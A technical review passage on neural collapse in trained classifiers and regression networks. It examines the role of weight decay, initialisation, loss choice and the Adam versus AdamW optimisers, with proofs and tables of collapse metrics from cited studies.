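The proof by Min and colleagues for two-layer ReLU networks relies on the weights starting out tiny. While they remain tiny, training mainly changes their directions. Each neuron either turns towards the average input of one class or stops responding to any training input. The proof assumes that inputs from different classes have negative cosine similarity, so a neuron that points towards one class is inactive for the others, and features from different classes become orthogonal.

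From then on, the loss splits into a separate problem for each class, and each problem involves only a two-layer linear network. The bias towards large margins drives the weights of each of these networks to rank one. All incoming weights for class k end up along a single direction u_k, the one that maximises the smallest projection of that class's inputs. The features of an input x are then

(u_k·x) × (a fixed vector for class k).

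If one input has twice the projection of another, its feature vector is twice as long. This variation doesn't fade with further training, because the lengths grow in proportion. Min and colleagues point out that normalising the feature lengths after training would give exact collapse.

For more than two classes, the proof needs stronger conditions, including that every neuron already starts close to one of the classes. Let μ_s be the smallest cosine within a class, and let −μ_d be the largest cosine between classes. For inputs of equal length, the proof requires

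1/(μ_d μ_s²) < 2K − 3.

With ten classes, the right-hand side is 17. Ten vectors cannot all have pairwise cosines below −1/9, so μ_d is at most 1/9 and inputs of the same class need cosines above 0.73. Few image datasets come close to meeting this requirement. Raw pixel values are never negative, so the cosine between two unprocessed images can't be negative either.

### Under squared loss, the starting point decides

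Under squared loss the weights stay finite, so initial imbalance doesn't become relatively small. In the free-feature model, the conservation law shows exactly what survives. Let W₀ and H₀ be the initial classifier and features. If the trained classifier ignores a direction a, then Wa = 0 and

‖Hᵀa‖² = ‖H₀ᵀa‖² − ‖W₀a‖².

Variation in ignored directions therefore never exceeds its initial level. If both matrices start close to zero, the final layers are almost balanced. An exact fit then forces HᵀH to be close to (YᵀY)^(1/2), which means collapsed features with orthogonal class means. Small initial weights can therefore lead to collapse without a penalty.

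How small the initial features need to be depends on the size of the final ones. For ten classes of 5,000 examples each, collapsed features have a total squared norm of K√n, or about 707. If the initial total is 7, the part the classifier ignores can be at most about 1% of the final total. But if each feature vector has 512 coordinates that all start at around 1, the initial total is 25.6 million. If the initial classifier is also small, most of that variation remains after a perfect fit.

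In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, Mixon and colleagues analysed training from a small initialisation in a model with an added bias. Early in training, the bias moves towards 1/K for every class, while W and H grow mostly within a particular subspace. Gradient flow that starts in this subspace stays there and converges to a collapsed solution, provided W₀ has rank at least K−1. The whole trajectory stayed close to the subspace in their experiment with three classes, but they did not prove that it must stay close.

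### The claim that weight decay is necessary

Rangamani and Banburski (2022), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Homogeneous Classifiers and the role of Weight Decay*, reach the opposite conclusion for squared loss. They argue that weight decay is necessary for collapse in homogeneous networks. Their key lemma states that without a penalty, a collapsed solution cannot fit one-hot labels exactly. If the correct output is α, the simplex frame makes every other output −α/(K−1), and the loss is

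½( (1 − α)² + α²/(K−1) ).

This is never less than 1/(2K), or 0.05 for ten classes, so a collapsed solution can't be a global minimum.

Under NC3, the classifier rows are proportional to the centred class means, which sum to zero. The logits of every example therefore also sum to zero, whereas the entries of a one-hot label sum to 1.

This rules out only one version of collapse. Suppose a network has as many feature dimensions as classes, maps every example of class k to the unit vector e_k, and has the identity matrix as its classifier W. It fits its labels exactly, with no bias and no penalty. The features have no variation within classes, the centred class means form an exact simplex frame, and the network classifies by nearest class mean. Only NC3, the alignment between the classifier rows and the centred class means, fails, and the failure is small when there are many classes. The standard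 metric is 0.32 for ten classes and 0.03 for a thousand. The alignment is perfect if we use the uncentred means, as Jacot and colleagues do.

Weight decay doesn't fix this failure of NC3 either. In the free-feature model without a bias, minimising the penalised squared loss also gives orthogonal class means and orthogonal classifier rows, so the NC3 metric is still 0.32 for ten classes. Adding a bias of 1/K to every logit fixes the failure because a simplex frame can then fit the labels exactly, and that fit doesn't require weight decay.

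Rangamani and Banburski's main theorem has a related problem. It states that a stationary point of a network with weight decay is collapsed if the network outputs 1 − ε for the correct class and ε/(K−1) for each other class. With these outputs, the errors sum to zero for every example. Weight decay makes the classifier matrix W proportional to a sum of errors times features at a stationary point, so the rows of W sum to zero, and without a bias the outputs do too. But the assumed outputs sum to 1, so no network without a bias can have them at a stationary point. An unpenalised bias would resolve the contradiction, but the lemma would then no longer hold.

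Collapse in general therefore does not require weight decay, at least in the sense that collapsed solutions exist without it. Training without decay from an ordinary starting point may still not reach them. In later work from the same group, *Deep Classifiers trained with the Square Loss*, Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2022) say that implicit bias may still produce good classifiers without weight decay and normalisation, though a good classifier need not be collapsed.

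### A vanishing penalty compared with none

Theorists often treat a very weak penalty as a stand-in for no penalty, which is justified for cross-entropy in the free-feature model. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) prove in *Imbalance Trouble* that as the penalty goes to zero, the logits of the penalised minimum converge in direction to the solution of the minimum-norm problem that Ji and colleagues studied. The two directions match only in this limit unless the classes are equal in size, in which case they match at every penalty strength that doesn't shrink the solution to zero.

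In the two-number model, a penalty of strength λ stops the product uw at log(1/λ), while unpenalised training brings it to roughly log t after time t, so stopping at time t is a little like using a penalty of strength 1/t. The match is weaker in deeper models because the penalised global minimum approaches the best solution of the minimum-norm problem, but unpenalised gradient flow may end at another stationary point.

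Under squared loss, the collapsed minima of the free-feature model approach a collapsed exact fit as the penalty goes to zero. With no penalty, however, every exact fit is a minimum, whether or not it is collapsed.

A finite training run smooths out this jump. Over a training time of T, weight decay multiplies a weight component that receives no loss gradient by about e^(−λT). For plain gradient descent on CIFAR-10, 200 epochs at batch size 128 and a constant step size of 0.1 give T ≈ 7,800. A decay of 0.0005 then leaves about 2% of such a component, while 0.00001 leaves about 92%. The weaker penalty has a fully collapsed minimum in the model, but in a run of this length it removes hardly more variation than no penalty would.

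## What happens when weight decay is turned up, down or off

In the free-feature model under squared loss, even a tiny penalty leaves only collapsed solutions. Regression networks, which predict numbers such as a steering angle, are a good place to look for this abrupt change in real networks because researchers usually train them with squared loss, which has a finite minimum even without a penalty.

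Regression has no classes, so Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, defined a regression version of collapse. If each example has t target values, collapse means that the features lie in a t-dimensional subspace, the rows of W span the same subspace, and the covariance of the targets determines the angles between those rows. To measure the first property, they rescale every feature vector to length 1 and take the average squared length of the part outside the features' top t principal components. This metric, NRC1, ranges from 0 to 1, and 0 means complete collapse.

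### Regression with and without decay

Andriopoulos and colleagues solved the free-feature model for regression. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the targets and let c = λ_Wλ_H, where λ_H now multiplies the average squared feature length instead of the sum. If c is positive but smaller than every eigenvalue of Σ, every minimum satisfies

WWᵀ = √(λ_H/λ_W) (Σ^(1/2) − √c I).

Without penalties, W and H form a minimum exactly when W has full rank and

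H = W⁺Y + (I − W⁺W)Z

for some matrix Z, where Y holds the targets. The second term contains the components that W ignores, and since Z is arbitrary, the features can fill the whole space. The angles between the rows of W are also free. Take two targets with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. As the penalties go to zero, the angle between the two rows of W approaches 70.5 degrees. With no penalty, any angle except 0 and 180 degrees fits the data equally well.

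They then trained networks on six datasets: three of simulated robots, two from a driving simulator and one of face photographs labelled with age. They found no collapse without weight decay, but a small amount of decay was enough to produce all three properties. They qualify this in the appendix, where they report a little collapse even at zero decay and attribute it to gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with small norms.

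Very long training helps explain why so little decay was enough. The main run on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, lasted 1.5 million epochs, or about 6 million steps of size 0.01. Over that time, a weight component that receives no loss gradient would shrink to about 0.25% of its initial size under a decay of 0.0001. In the 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run considered earlier, it would shrink to 46%. The runs on image data lasted only 100 epochs.

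*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a wider range of decay strengths. The table shows two tasks, each with six targets and 20,000 training examples. The network receives the joint positions and velocities of a running robot in Halfcheetah, and camera images in Cheetah-run.

| Decay | Halfcheetah NRC1 | Halfcheetah test error | Cheetah-run NRC1 | Cheetah-run test error |
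|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.645 | 3.352 |
| 0.00001 | 0.235 | 0.271 | 0.665 | 3.241 |
| 0.0001 | 0.166 | 0.265 | 0.648 | 3.001 |
| 0.0005 | 0.059 | 0.293 | 0.021 | 2.377 |
| 0.001 | 0.034 | 0.352 | 0.023 | 2.210 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.574 | 0.014 | 2.435 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.703 | 0.007 | 2.725 |

On Cheetah-run, NRC1 fell about thirtyfold when weight decay rose from 0.0001 to 0.0005. On Halfcheetah, it fell gradually. Even without weight decay, three quarters of the squared feature length on Halfcheetah lay in six dimensions.

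The gradual fall doesn't match the free-feature model, where any positive penalty removes all the variation outside the t dimensions. Too little training time can't fully explain the mismatch. The Halfcheetah runs lasted about 1.5 million steps of size 0.01, long enough for a decay of 0.0005 to shrink an unused weight component to less than 0.1% of its initial size, but NRC1 was still 0.059. The remaining variation probably comes from weights that the loss gradient keeps from shrinking because they also produce useful parts of the features.

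Dong and colleagues found that features collapsed even without weight decay on two harder tasks, including one with 30 targets in which a simulated hand moves a ball. NRC1 is easier to satisfy on that task because the features may use 30 dimensions. Strong dropout could also collapse the features without weight decay, whereas mild dropout spread them out. With mild weight decay, deeper networks collapsed more, in line with the low-rank bias of deep models.

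In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) also looked at the layers below the last one. They trained a ResNet18 for 250 epochs to predict speed and steering from 50,000 driving-simulator images, with weight decays of 0, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005. Only the strongest decay produced collapse. The other networks also reached low training and test loss, but their features were spread over more dimensions and aligned poorly with the weights.

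Rangamani and Unal conclude that weight decay is necessary for collapse across several layers. They also note that with too little decay, the features can become low-dimensional without aligning with the weights. This may reconcile their conclusion with the zero-decay results of Dong and colleagues, who measured the dimension of the features but not their alignment with W.

### Decay and the timing of collapse in classifiers

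Several studies have found that stronger weight decay brings stronger collapse in classifiers. Pan and Cao saw this in networks with batch normalisation, and Zhao and colleagues saw it with stochastic gradient descent, where more momentum strengthened the effect. Rupa instead asked when collapse happens and how long the feature vectors are at that moment.

Rupa's main experiments used a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on MNIST with Adam and coupled decay. Training had two phases. The first used cross-entropy for 200 epochs, and the second used squared loss with one-hot targets. A network counted as collapsed once NC1, the simpler ratio of within-class to between-class variance, fell below 0.01. The results for three seeds at each decay strength were:

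| Decay | Seeds that collapsed | Average epochs from switch to collapse | Average feature length at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 of 3 | 180 | 1.04 |
| 0.00005 | 3 of 3 | 90 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 97 | 1.08 |
| 0.0005 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Increasing weight decay tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, roughly halved the time to collapse but hardly changed the feature length. Since the sweep has no run at zero decay, it can't show whether decay is necessary for collapse.

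The switch of loss probably explains much of this effect. Cross-entropy favours large logits, and the average feature length was about 27 early in the first phase. Squared loss pulls the correct logit back to 1, and by the time of collapse the features were about 25 times shorter. Rupa's timings therefore describe how a network responds to a new loss, and weight decay could affect the onset of collapse differently in ordinary cross-entropy training.

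A single run by Rupa with cross-entropy alone did not collapse. It used a decay of 0.0001, and training accuracy passed 99% by epoch 20, but over 600 epochs NC1 never fell below 0.076 and the feature length stayed between 11 and 25. Papyan and colleagues observed collapse on MNIST within 350 epochs of cross-entropy training, using stochastic gradient descent and five times as much decay. Rupa's run shows that 600 epochs can be too few, but we can't tell from it which of these differences mattered.

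Rupa also measured feature length at collapse for this fully connected network and a ResNet20, each on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Within each pair of model and dataset, the standard deviation was less than 8% of the mean. However, only the fully connected network on MNIST was tested with varied settings, in 12 runs. The other five pairs each had three seeds of one setting, so their small spread is evidence that feature length is repeatable, but not that it is independent of decay.

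Feature length depended more on the NC1 cut-off used for measurement than on the weight decay. At decays of 0.00001 and 0.00005, features measured when NC1 passed 0.02 were 16% to 17% longer than those measured when it passed 0.01. Lengths differed by less than 10% across the three decay strengths that led to collapse.

In another experiment, Rupa changed the feature length directly. At the end of the cross-entropy phase, Rupa multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3, left them alone, or multiplied them by 3, which gave average feature lengths of 4.9, 16.2 and 48.7. After training with squared loss, all nine runs collapsed at an average length between 1.05 and 1.10, and the time to collapse did not differ significantly. Rupa concludes that training draws the features towards this length, but that reaching it doesn't trigger collapse.

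This result doesn't show what determines the length, because fitting the labels doesn't fix how the size of the logits is divided between the features and the classifier. Weight decay is an obvious candidate, but every run in this experiment used the same decay, so Adam or the path of training could also be responsible.

### Why the feature length barely depends on decay

One explanation comes from the free-feature model, where feature length under squared loss depends mainly on the ratio of the two penalties, as long as both are weak. In the earlier worked example, making both penalties ten times weaker would lengthen the features by less than 1%. Under cross-entropy, where weaker penalties allow larger logits, the increase would still be only about 17%.

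Ordinary weight decay usually applies the same strength to all layers. Increasing it multiplies the whole penalty by the same factor, so the balance of weight sizes across layers that minimises the penalty stays the same as long as the network still fits its labels. Feature length can therefore remain stable even if decay determines it.

Andriopoulos and colleagues tested the role of the ratio in regression by penalising the features directly. They kept λ_W at 0.01 and increased λ_H. The features became shorter and the rows of W longer, as the model predicts.

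Rupa calculates the feature length by assuming a simplex frame in which features and classifier rows are equally long. For ten classes this gives about 0.95, close to the measured 1.05. But assuming equal lengths amounts to choosing the ratio of the penalties in advance, so the calculation explains why the length hardly changes with decay much better than it explains the length itself.

On MNIST, the ResNet20's features had length 5.87 at collapse, more than five times the length of the fully connected network's. In the free-feature model, length grows with the fourth root of λ_W/λ_H, so this difference would require a ratio almost a thousand times larger. A real network has no separate λ_H, and the penalty for longer features depends on its architecture and data. The two networks were also trained with different optimisers, but the gap grew when Rupa trained both with Adam.

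### How much decay is too much

In the free-feature model for regression, the best solution stops fitting the targets' directions of variation one at a time as the penalty grows. Once c exceeds an eigenvalue of Σ, the solution predicts only the average along the corresponding direction. The smallest eigenvalue for the Reacher data is 0.0097, so penalties of λ_W = λ_H = 0.1 would be enough to lose one of its two directions. If c exceeds the largest eigenvalue, W and H are both zero.

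Rangamani and Unal saw a milder version of this in fully connected networks on synthetic data. With a weight decay of 0.001, the features collapsed into a low-dimensional space and aligned with the weights, but training and test loss were both higher than with less decay.

The failure in Rupa's sweep looks different. At a decay of 0.0005, NC1 stalled near 0.03 and the feature norms stayed larger than in the runs that collapsed. If the penalty had overpowered the loss, as in the free-feature model, the norms should have been smaller. Rupa describes this network as too heavily regularised to collapse, but does not identify a mechanism.

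That limit does not carry over to other settings, because the safe maximum depends at least on the model, the data and the optimiser. Rupa's ResNet20 runs used stochastic gradient descent with a default decay of 0.001, twice the value that stopped the fully connected network, and every seed collapsed on all three datasets. In regression, 0.001 was too much for Rangamani and Unal's synthetic data, while 0.005 worked well on their driving images.

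When Rupa trained the fully connected network with the ResNet's optimiser settings, including a step size of 0.1, the features shrank to zero. This resembles the zero solution of the free-feature model, although the large step size may have contributed.

### What a finite run can show

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, explain why a slow collapse can look like no collapse. They build on the proof by Jacot and colleagues, in which the network first fits its labels and then collapses. With ten times less weight decay, the network fits its labels just as quickly, but the time by which collapse is guaranteed is ten times as long. This time is an upper bound, so collapse may happen earlier. In Rupa's sweep, ten times less decay only doubled the time after the switch.

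Comparing decay strengths after the same number of epochs therefore puts weak decay at a disadvantage. In Rangamani and Unal's driving runs, a decay of 0.00005 could have removed at most about a third of an unused weight component, even if the step size had never been reduced. The lack of collapse at that strength is therefore weak evidence about what longer training would have produced. Andriopoulos and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training longer when the decay was very small, but no amount of extra training can make up for a decay of zero.

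Even after long training, the metrics usually level off above zero. The network may have reached a solution that is not fully collapsed, or the step size may have become too small for further progress. Rupa's fully connected runs gradually lowered the step size, which makes these two causes hard to tell apart. Restarting training with a larger step size, or extending it at a constant one, would help distinguish them.

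Whether a run counts as collapsed also depends on the cut-off. Rupa used 0.01 for most ReLU networks but 0.05 for shallow networks, for some other activation functions, and for the fully connected network on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, where NC1 did not get below 0.01. Under the looser cut-off, the runs at a decay of 0.0005 would count as collapsed, since their NC1 stalled near 0.03. On FashionMNIST, NC1 fell below 0.05 at about epoch 237 and was still falling when training ended, at 0.012. Reporting the whole curve is more informative than reporting only whether a run collapsed.

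The choice of metric can also change the answer. Because NC1 is a ratio, it may not be small even when a network sends every input to nearly the same point. Sakamoto and Sato instead divide the within-class variance by the squared length of the longest feature vector. This measures only how much each class shrinks, and it would also be zero if all classes shared a single non-zero point. A second metric, such as NC2, is therefore needed to check that the classes remain apart.

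### Does stronger collapse come with better test results?

In the regression sweeps, stronger collapse often did not bring lower test error. On Halfcheetah, test error was lowest at a decay of 0.0001, when NRC1, which approaches zero as features collapse, was still 0.166. At a decay of 0.01, the features had collapsed almost completely and the error was more than twice as high. On Cheetah-run, test error was lowest at a decay of 0.001, by which point most of the collapse had occurred, and rose at higher values. When Dong and colleagues let the trained networks control the simulated robot, performance also peaked at a decay of 0.001, at 55.4 out of 100, compared with 28.9 without decay and 14.4 at a decay of 0.01.

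Dong and colleagues explain the harm through intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. A curved line has intrinsic dimension 1 even if it winds through many dimensions. If the features have a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets, a smooth map from features to predictions cannot reach every possible target. On Halfcheetah, the targets had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 5.3. The estimate for the features fell from 6.2 at a weight decay of 0.001 to 3.9 at 0.005.

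This explains the worst results better than the first rise in error. Test error on Halfcheetah had already risen by a third at a decay of 0.001, when the features still had more intrinsic dimensions than the targets. Collapse to t dimensions also need not destroy any information, since in the free-feature model with weak penalties the targets can be recovered exactly from the collapsed features. A penalty strong enough to worsen the fit may therefore cause both the damage and the extreme collapse.

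For classification, Sakamoto and Sato found a more favourable pattern. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with AdamW, starting from weights eight times their usual size. Starting with weights this large can cause grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. Across several decay strengths and five seeds, test accuracy rose at about the time within-class variance fell, and stronger decay made both happen earlier.

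They also prove an upper bound on test error that tightens as the features of new examples cluster more closely within their classes, provided the class means stay on the correct side of the decision boundaries. A second bound limits how far this clustering can differ between training examples and new ones. The difference shrinks as the number of examples per class grows, but the bound also depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. Weight decay can reduce those sizes directly, so it might improve test accuracy partly by means other than collapse.

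To separate the two effects, researchers would need to change the amount of collapse without changing the decay. Dong and colleagues came close to this in regression by varying dropout with weight decay switched off. Test error again rose when the intrinsic dimension of the features fell below that of the targets. But dropout also affects how well a network fits its data, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of collapse either.

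## Why Adam and AdamW lead to different geometries

Adam with an L2 penalty rescales the weight decay along with the gradient, which is called coupled decay, while AdamW applies the decay without that rescaling. Zhao and colleagues found that Adam often produced collapsed networks and AdamW did not. They concluded that optimisers that rescale each weight's step need coupled decay for full collapse.

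Their main experiment trained two convolutional networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. It compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and Signum, each with coupled decay and with decoupled decay (SGDW, AdamW and SignumW). Signum uses only the sign of the momentum-averaged gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. Three step sizes, six momentum values and six decay strengths for each combination gave 3,888 runs of 200 epochs, of which about 2,500 reached 99% training accuracy. For AdamW and SignumW they tried decay strengths as high as 10, because they expected decoupling to weaken the effect.

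### A test based on the classifier's rows

NC2 and NC3 are hard to follow mathematically during training, so Zhao and colleagues introduced a simpler quantity. With w_k for row k of the classifier, it is

NC0 = (1/K) ‖w_1 + … + w_K‖².

When the classes are equal in size, the centred class means sum to zero. Under NC3, the classifier rows are proportional to these means, so NC0 must be zero. Zhao and colleagues derive this from NC2 and NC3 together, but NC3 is enough.

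The converse fails because rows can sum to zero in many uncollapsed arrangements. Failing NC0 does not always rule out collapse either, because NC3 compares only directions and so requires the row sum to become small relative to W, not small in itself. If W keeps growing, as it does under cross-entropy without weight decay, a constant row sum becomes negligible by comparison and NC3 can still hold. Zhao and colleagues also measured the row sum divided by ‖W‖. With weight decay, the trends were almost the same, but without weight decay, the normalised version no longer tracked NC1, NC2 and NC3.

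### Why the row sum fades under SGD

For an example with features h, true class y and predicted probabilities p_k, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to row k is

(p_k − 1)h if k = y, and p_k h otherwise.

The probabilities sum to 1, so the gradients of all K rows sum to zero. This holds for every example, and therefore for every batch, whatever the layers below look like. In plain SGD only the decay acts on the row sum r:

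r ← (1 − ηλ) r.

Kunin and colleagues had already derived this exponential decay from the fact that shifting all logits equally leaves the softmax unchanged. Their prediction closely matched the final layer in the VGG-16 experiment described earlier. The argument is specific to cross-entropy, because under squared loss an example's errors need not sum to zero.

Momentum changes the rate at which r shrinks only if the decay is coupled. In SGDW, the momentum average contains only loss gradients, whose rows sum to zero, so each step multiplies r by 1 − ηλ at any momentum β. In coupled SGD, momentum makes r shrink faster by a factor of about 1/(1 − β), just as it speeds up the balancing of layers.

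The SGDW formula predicts that r loses 69% of its length over 200 epochs on FashionMNIST with the step size of 0.0679 and decay of 0.0005 that Papyan and colleagues used, allowing for the two tenfold cuts in step size. Measured NC0 fell by 68.9% in the SGDW run that followed their set-up. The match also suggests that the reported NC0 values are plain lengths ‖r‖, although the theorems use the squared length.

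### Why sign-based steps create a row sum

Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its updates no longer cancel across classes. If a three-class gradient for one feature coordinate is (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3), SGD changes the three weights in proportion to (0.6, −0.3, −0.3), which sums to zero. An optimiser that keeps only the signs of the gradients changes them by (1, −1, −1), which sums to −1.

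Zhao and colleagues analysed this effect in sign descent, which is Adam without its averages over past steps and without the small constant ε that prevents division by zero. They took one example per class, fixed the features at a simplex frame with K coordinates and trained only W, starting from zero. In each column of W, one weight has a negative gradient and the other K − 1 have positive gradients. Every step therefore raises that weight by η and lowers each of the others by η, so the column total falls by (K − 2)η.

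With decoupled decay these signs never change, and W converges to

(1/λ)(2I − J),

where J is the matrix of ones. Every column sums to −(K − 2)/λ, which gives NC0 = (K − 2)²/λ². Stronger decay makes this number smaller, but it shrinks the rest of W just as much. For ten classes, 64% of ‖W‖² comes from the average row at any decay strength. This may be part of the reason why raising AdamW's decay by several orders of magnitude did not bring its NC0 and NC3 down to Adam's.

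With coupled decay, the optimiser takes the sign of the gradient plus λW, and that sign can flip. Write a for the diagonal entries of W and −b for the others. Both a and b grow by η per step at first, so the row sum grows as before. But the gradient on each off-diagonal weight is K − 1 times smaller than on the diagonal one, so the decay term catches up with it sooner. From then on b hovers around its balance point while a continues to grow, until a is about (K − 1)b. Each column then sums to roughly zero. With a fixed step size the weights keep jumping around that point, and Zhao and colleagues prove that some schedule of shrinking steps brings NC0 to zero. (The paper's overview table appears to list the coupled and decoupled results the wrong way round.)

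If coupled training converges, the gradient plus λW must be zero, whatever rescaling the optimiser applies. Summing the rows of this condition, which defines a stationary point of the ordinary L2-penalised loss, gives λr = 0. AdamW converges to a different set of points, where the *rescaled* gradient balances λW.

### What the trained networks looked like

The first comparison is of ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, following the set-up of Papyan and colleagues:

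| Optimiser | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

Every decoupled version did worse than the coupled one on all four metrics. SignumW had by far the largest row sum, and its NC2 ended up worse than at initialisation. AdamW's row sum was much smaller, probably because Adam averages squared gradients over many batches, which makes the step sizes more alike across rows than taking signs does.

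SGDW's NC3 was as bad as AdamW's, although its row sum was only a tenth as long. A large row sum therefore can't be the only cause of poor alignment in these runs.

The picture changes if we take the run with the lowest NC3 for each optimiser:

| Optimiser | Decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGDW | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
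| Adam | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 5 | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

SGDW now has the lowest NC3, so decoupling does no harm when the optimiser doesn't rescale individual weights. The AdamW run has the lowest NC2 and shares the lowest NC1, but its classifier is poorly aligned. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. These are single runs chosen for their NC3, so small differences between them mean little. The AdamW run still shows that AdamW can produce collapsed features.

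Zhao and colleagues also extended AdamW training on FashionMNIST to 2,000 epochs. NC1 and NC2 improved for some decay strengths, while NC0 and NC3 barely changed.

### Does a large row sum matter?

Adding the same vector v to every classifier row adds v·h to every logit of an example, which changes neither the loss nor the predicted class. A non-zero row sum comes from such a shared vector, the average row. Subtracting it from each row makes the sum zero without changing the loss or the predictions.

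In the sign-descent model, this subtraction turns the supposedly uncollapsed limit into

(2/λ)(I − J/K),

which is an exact simplex frame, perfectly aligned with the features. The theorem therefore shows that sign descent with decoupled decay fails NC3 as usually measured. It does not show that the optimiser finds a functionally different classifier. And since the features are fixed in advance, it has no bearing on NC1 or NC2.

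We can work out how much a shared vector contributes to the NC3 score. Let ρ be the share of ‖W‖² that comes from the average row, and let c be the cosine between the centred classifier and the class means, treating each matrix as one long vector. Because the centred means sum to zero, the shared vector adds nothing to the inner product of W and M, but it does lengthen W. The result is

NC3² = 2 − 2c√(1 − ρ).

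In the sign-descent limit for ten classes, c = 1 and ρ = 0.64, so NC3 is 0.89 despite perfect alignment after centring. For AdamW's best run, an NC3 of 0.49 would follow from perfect alignment and ρ = 0.23, but it could equally come from a small ρ and real misalignment. Zhao and colleagues did not centre the classifier before computing NC3. Doing so would be a simple way to distinguish these two explanations.

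Across their 399 runs of ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, NC0 explained 73% of the variation in NC3 but was less closely related to NC1 and NC2. By the same formula, a larger row sum raises NC3 even if nothing else about the network changes, so part of the correlation between NC0 and NC3 is built into the metric. Some of the disagreement about AdamW may also come from different definitions of collapse. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier paper that counted AdamW networks with an NC3 of around 0.5 as collapsed.

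Language models give independent evidence that the shift is real and comes from Adam. Their final layer has one row, called an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that SGD keeps the average row fixed, while Adam moves it because rare tokens get relatively larger steps. The derivation involves no weight decay, so Adam's rescaling is enough to create the shift. Coupled Adam makes all rows share one average of squared gradients, which restores the cancellation that keeps the average row fixed under SGD. The name is unrelated to coupled weight decay. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this change reduced the length of the average row from 82% to 3% of the typical row length, and the test loss fell from 3.03 to 2.97. The loss was slightly worse in the largest of the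 small-scale models when it was trained on the least data.

A shared vector can also cause errors when arithmetic is imprecise. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) give the example of eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first token should get probability 0.142, but if 128.5 is rounded to 128, it gets 0.091. Subtracting the average row after every step doesn't change the probabilities or gradients in exact arithmetic. It kept their models from diverging significantly at high step sizes, whereas weight decay helped only a little. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) suggests that the same drift may explain why logits grow in language models. This kind of rounding should hardly matter in a ten-class image network with moderate logits.

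### Coupling or strength?

Centring the classifier cannot fully explain the difference between Adam and AdamW, because AdamW was also clearly worse in the first table on NC1 and NC2, which depend only on the features. Zhao and colleagues mixed the two kinds of decay in ResNet9 on MNIST, holding the total at 0.0005 and gradually shifting it from decoupled to coupled. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. They read this as evidence that coupling is critical for collapse but not for generalisation.

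But the same λ can produce very different amounts of decay. Over 200 epochs on MNIST with the paper's schedule, decoupled decay of 0.0005 shrinks a weight that gets no loss gradient by 2% at the smallest Adam step size tested and by 16% at the largest, so decay was very weak at the AdamW end of the mixture. With coupled decay, once such a weight's past gradients have faded from Adam's average, λθ is the whole gradient, and Adam rescales it to a step of about η however small λ is. At a step size of 0.001, a weight of 0.05 would reach zero in about 50 steps.

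The mixture therefore changed the effective strength of the decay as well as its type. The best AdamW run, with a decay of 5, is a counterexample to the idea that coupling itself collapses the features. The same doubt applies to the follow-up with ResNet50 on ImageNet, where Adam and AdamW used the same decay strengths, at most 0.001, and a step size of only 0.0003. A preliminary test with vision transformers on CIFAR-10 gave less clear results. NC3 fell and then rose as decay increased, with both Adam and AdamW. Zhao and colleagues included every run with training accuracy above 50%, so many of these networks may have been far from the terminal phase.

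They ran a cleaner test on the unconstrained features model, training the features too, with ten classes, 10,000 examples and 512 feature dimensions. NC0 and NC3 stayed at least ten times larger under AdamW than under Adam or SGD with momentum and decoupled decay. This confirms that rescaling and decoupling together cause NC3 to fail, though they again did not centre W.

Momentum can also change how strongly weight decay acts. The two runs mentioned at the start of the report, with almost the same final loss but different collapse metrics, had momentum of 0.7 and 0.9. Zhao and colleagues conclude that momentum does more than speed up the fit. In coupled SGD, however, raising momentum from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the rate at which decay acts. Once both networks fit their data, the one with momentum 0.9 has had about three times as much decay to remove whatever isn't needed to keep the loss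 low. Momentum could therefore promote collapse without any separate effect on geometry.

The case for weight decay itself is stronger. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with SGD and no decay for 2,000 epochs, and compared the lowest metrics with those from 200 epochs with decay:

| | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay, 2,000 epochs | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| With decay, 200 epochs | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

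Row sums don't explain the gap in NC1 and NC2. Neither does a lack of fit, since the runs without decay had perfect training accuracy by epoch 40. The step size in those runs fell a hundredfold during training, so we don't know what NC1 and NC2 would have been with a constant step size.

### The limit depends on a small constant

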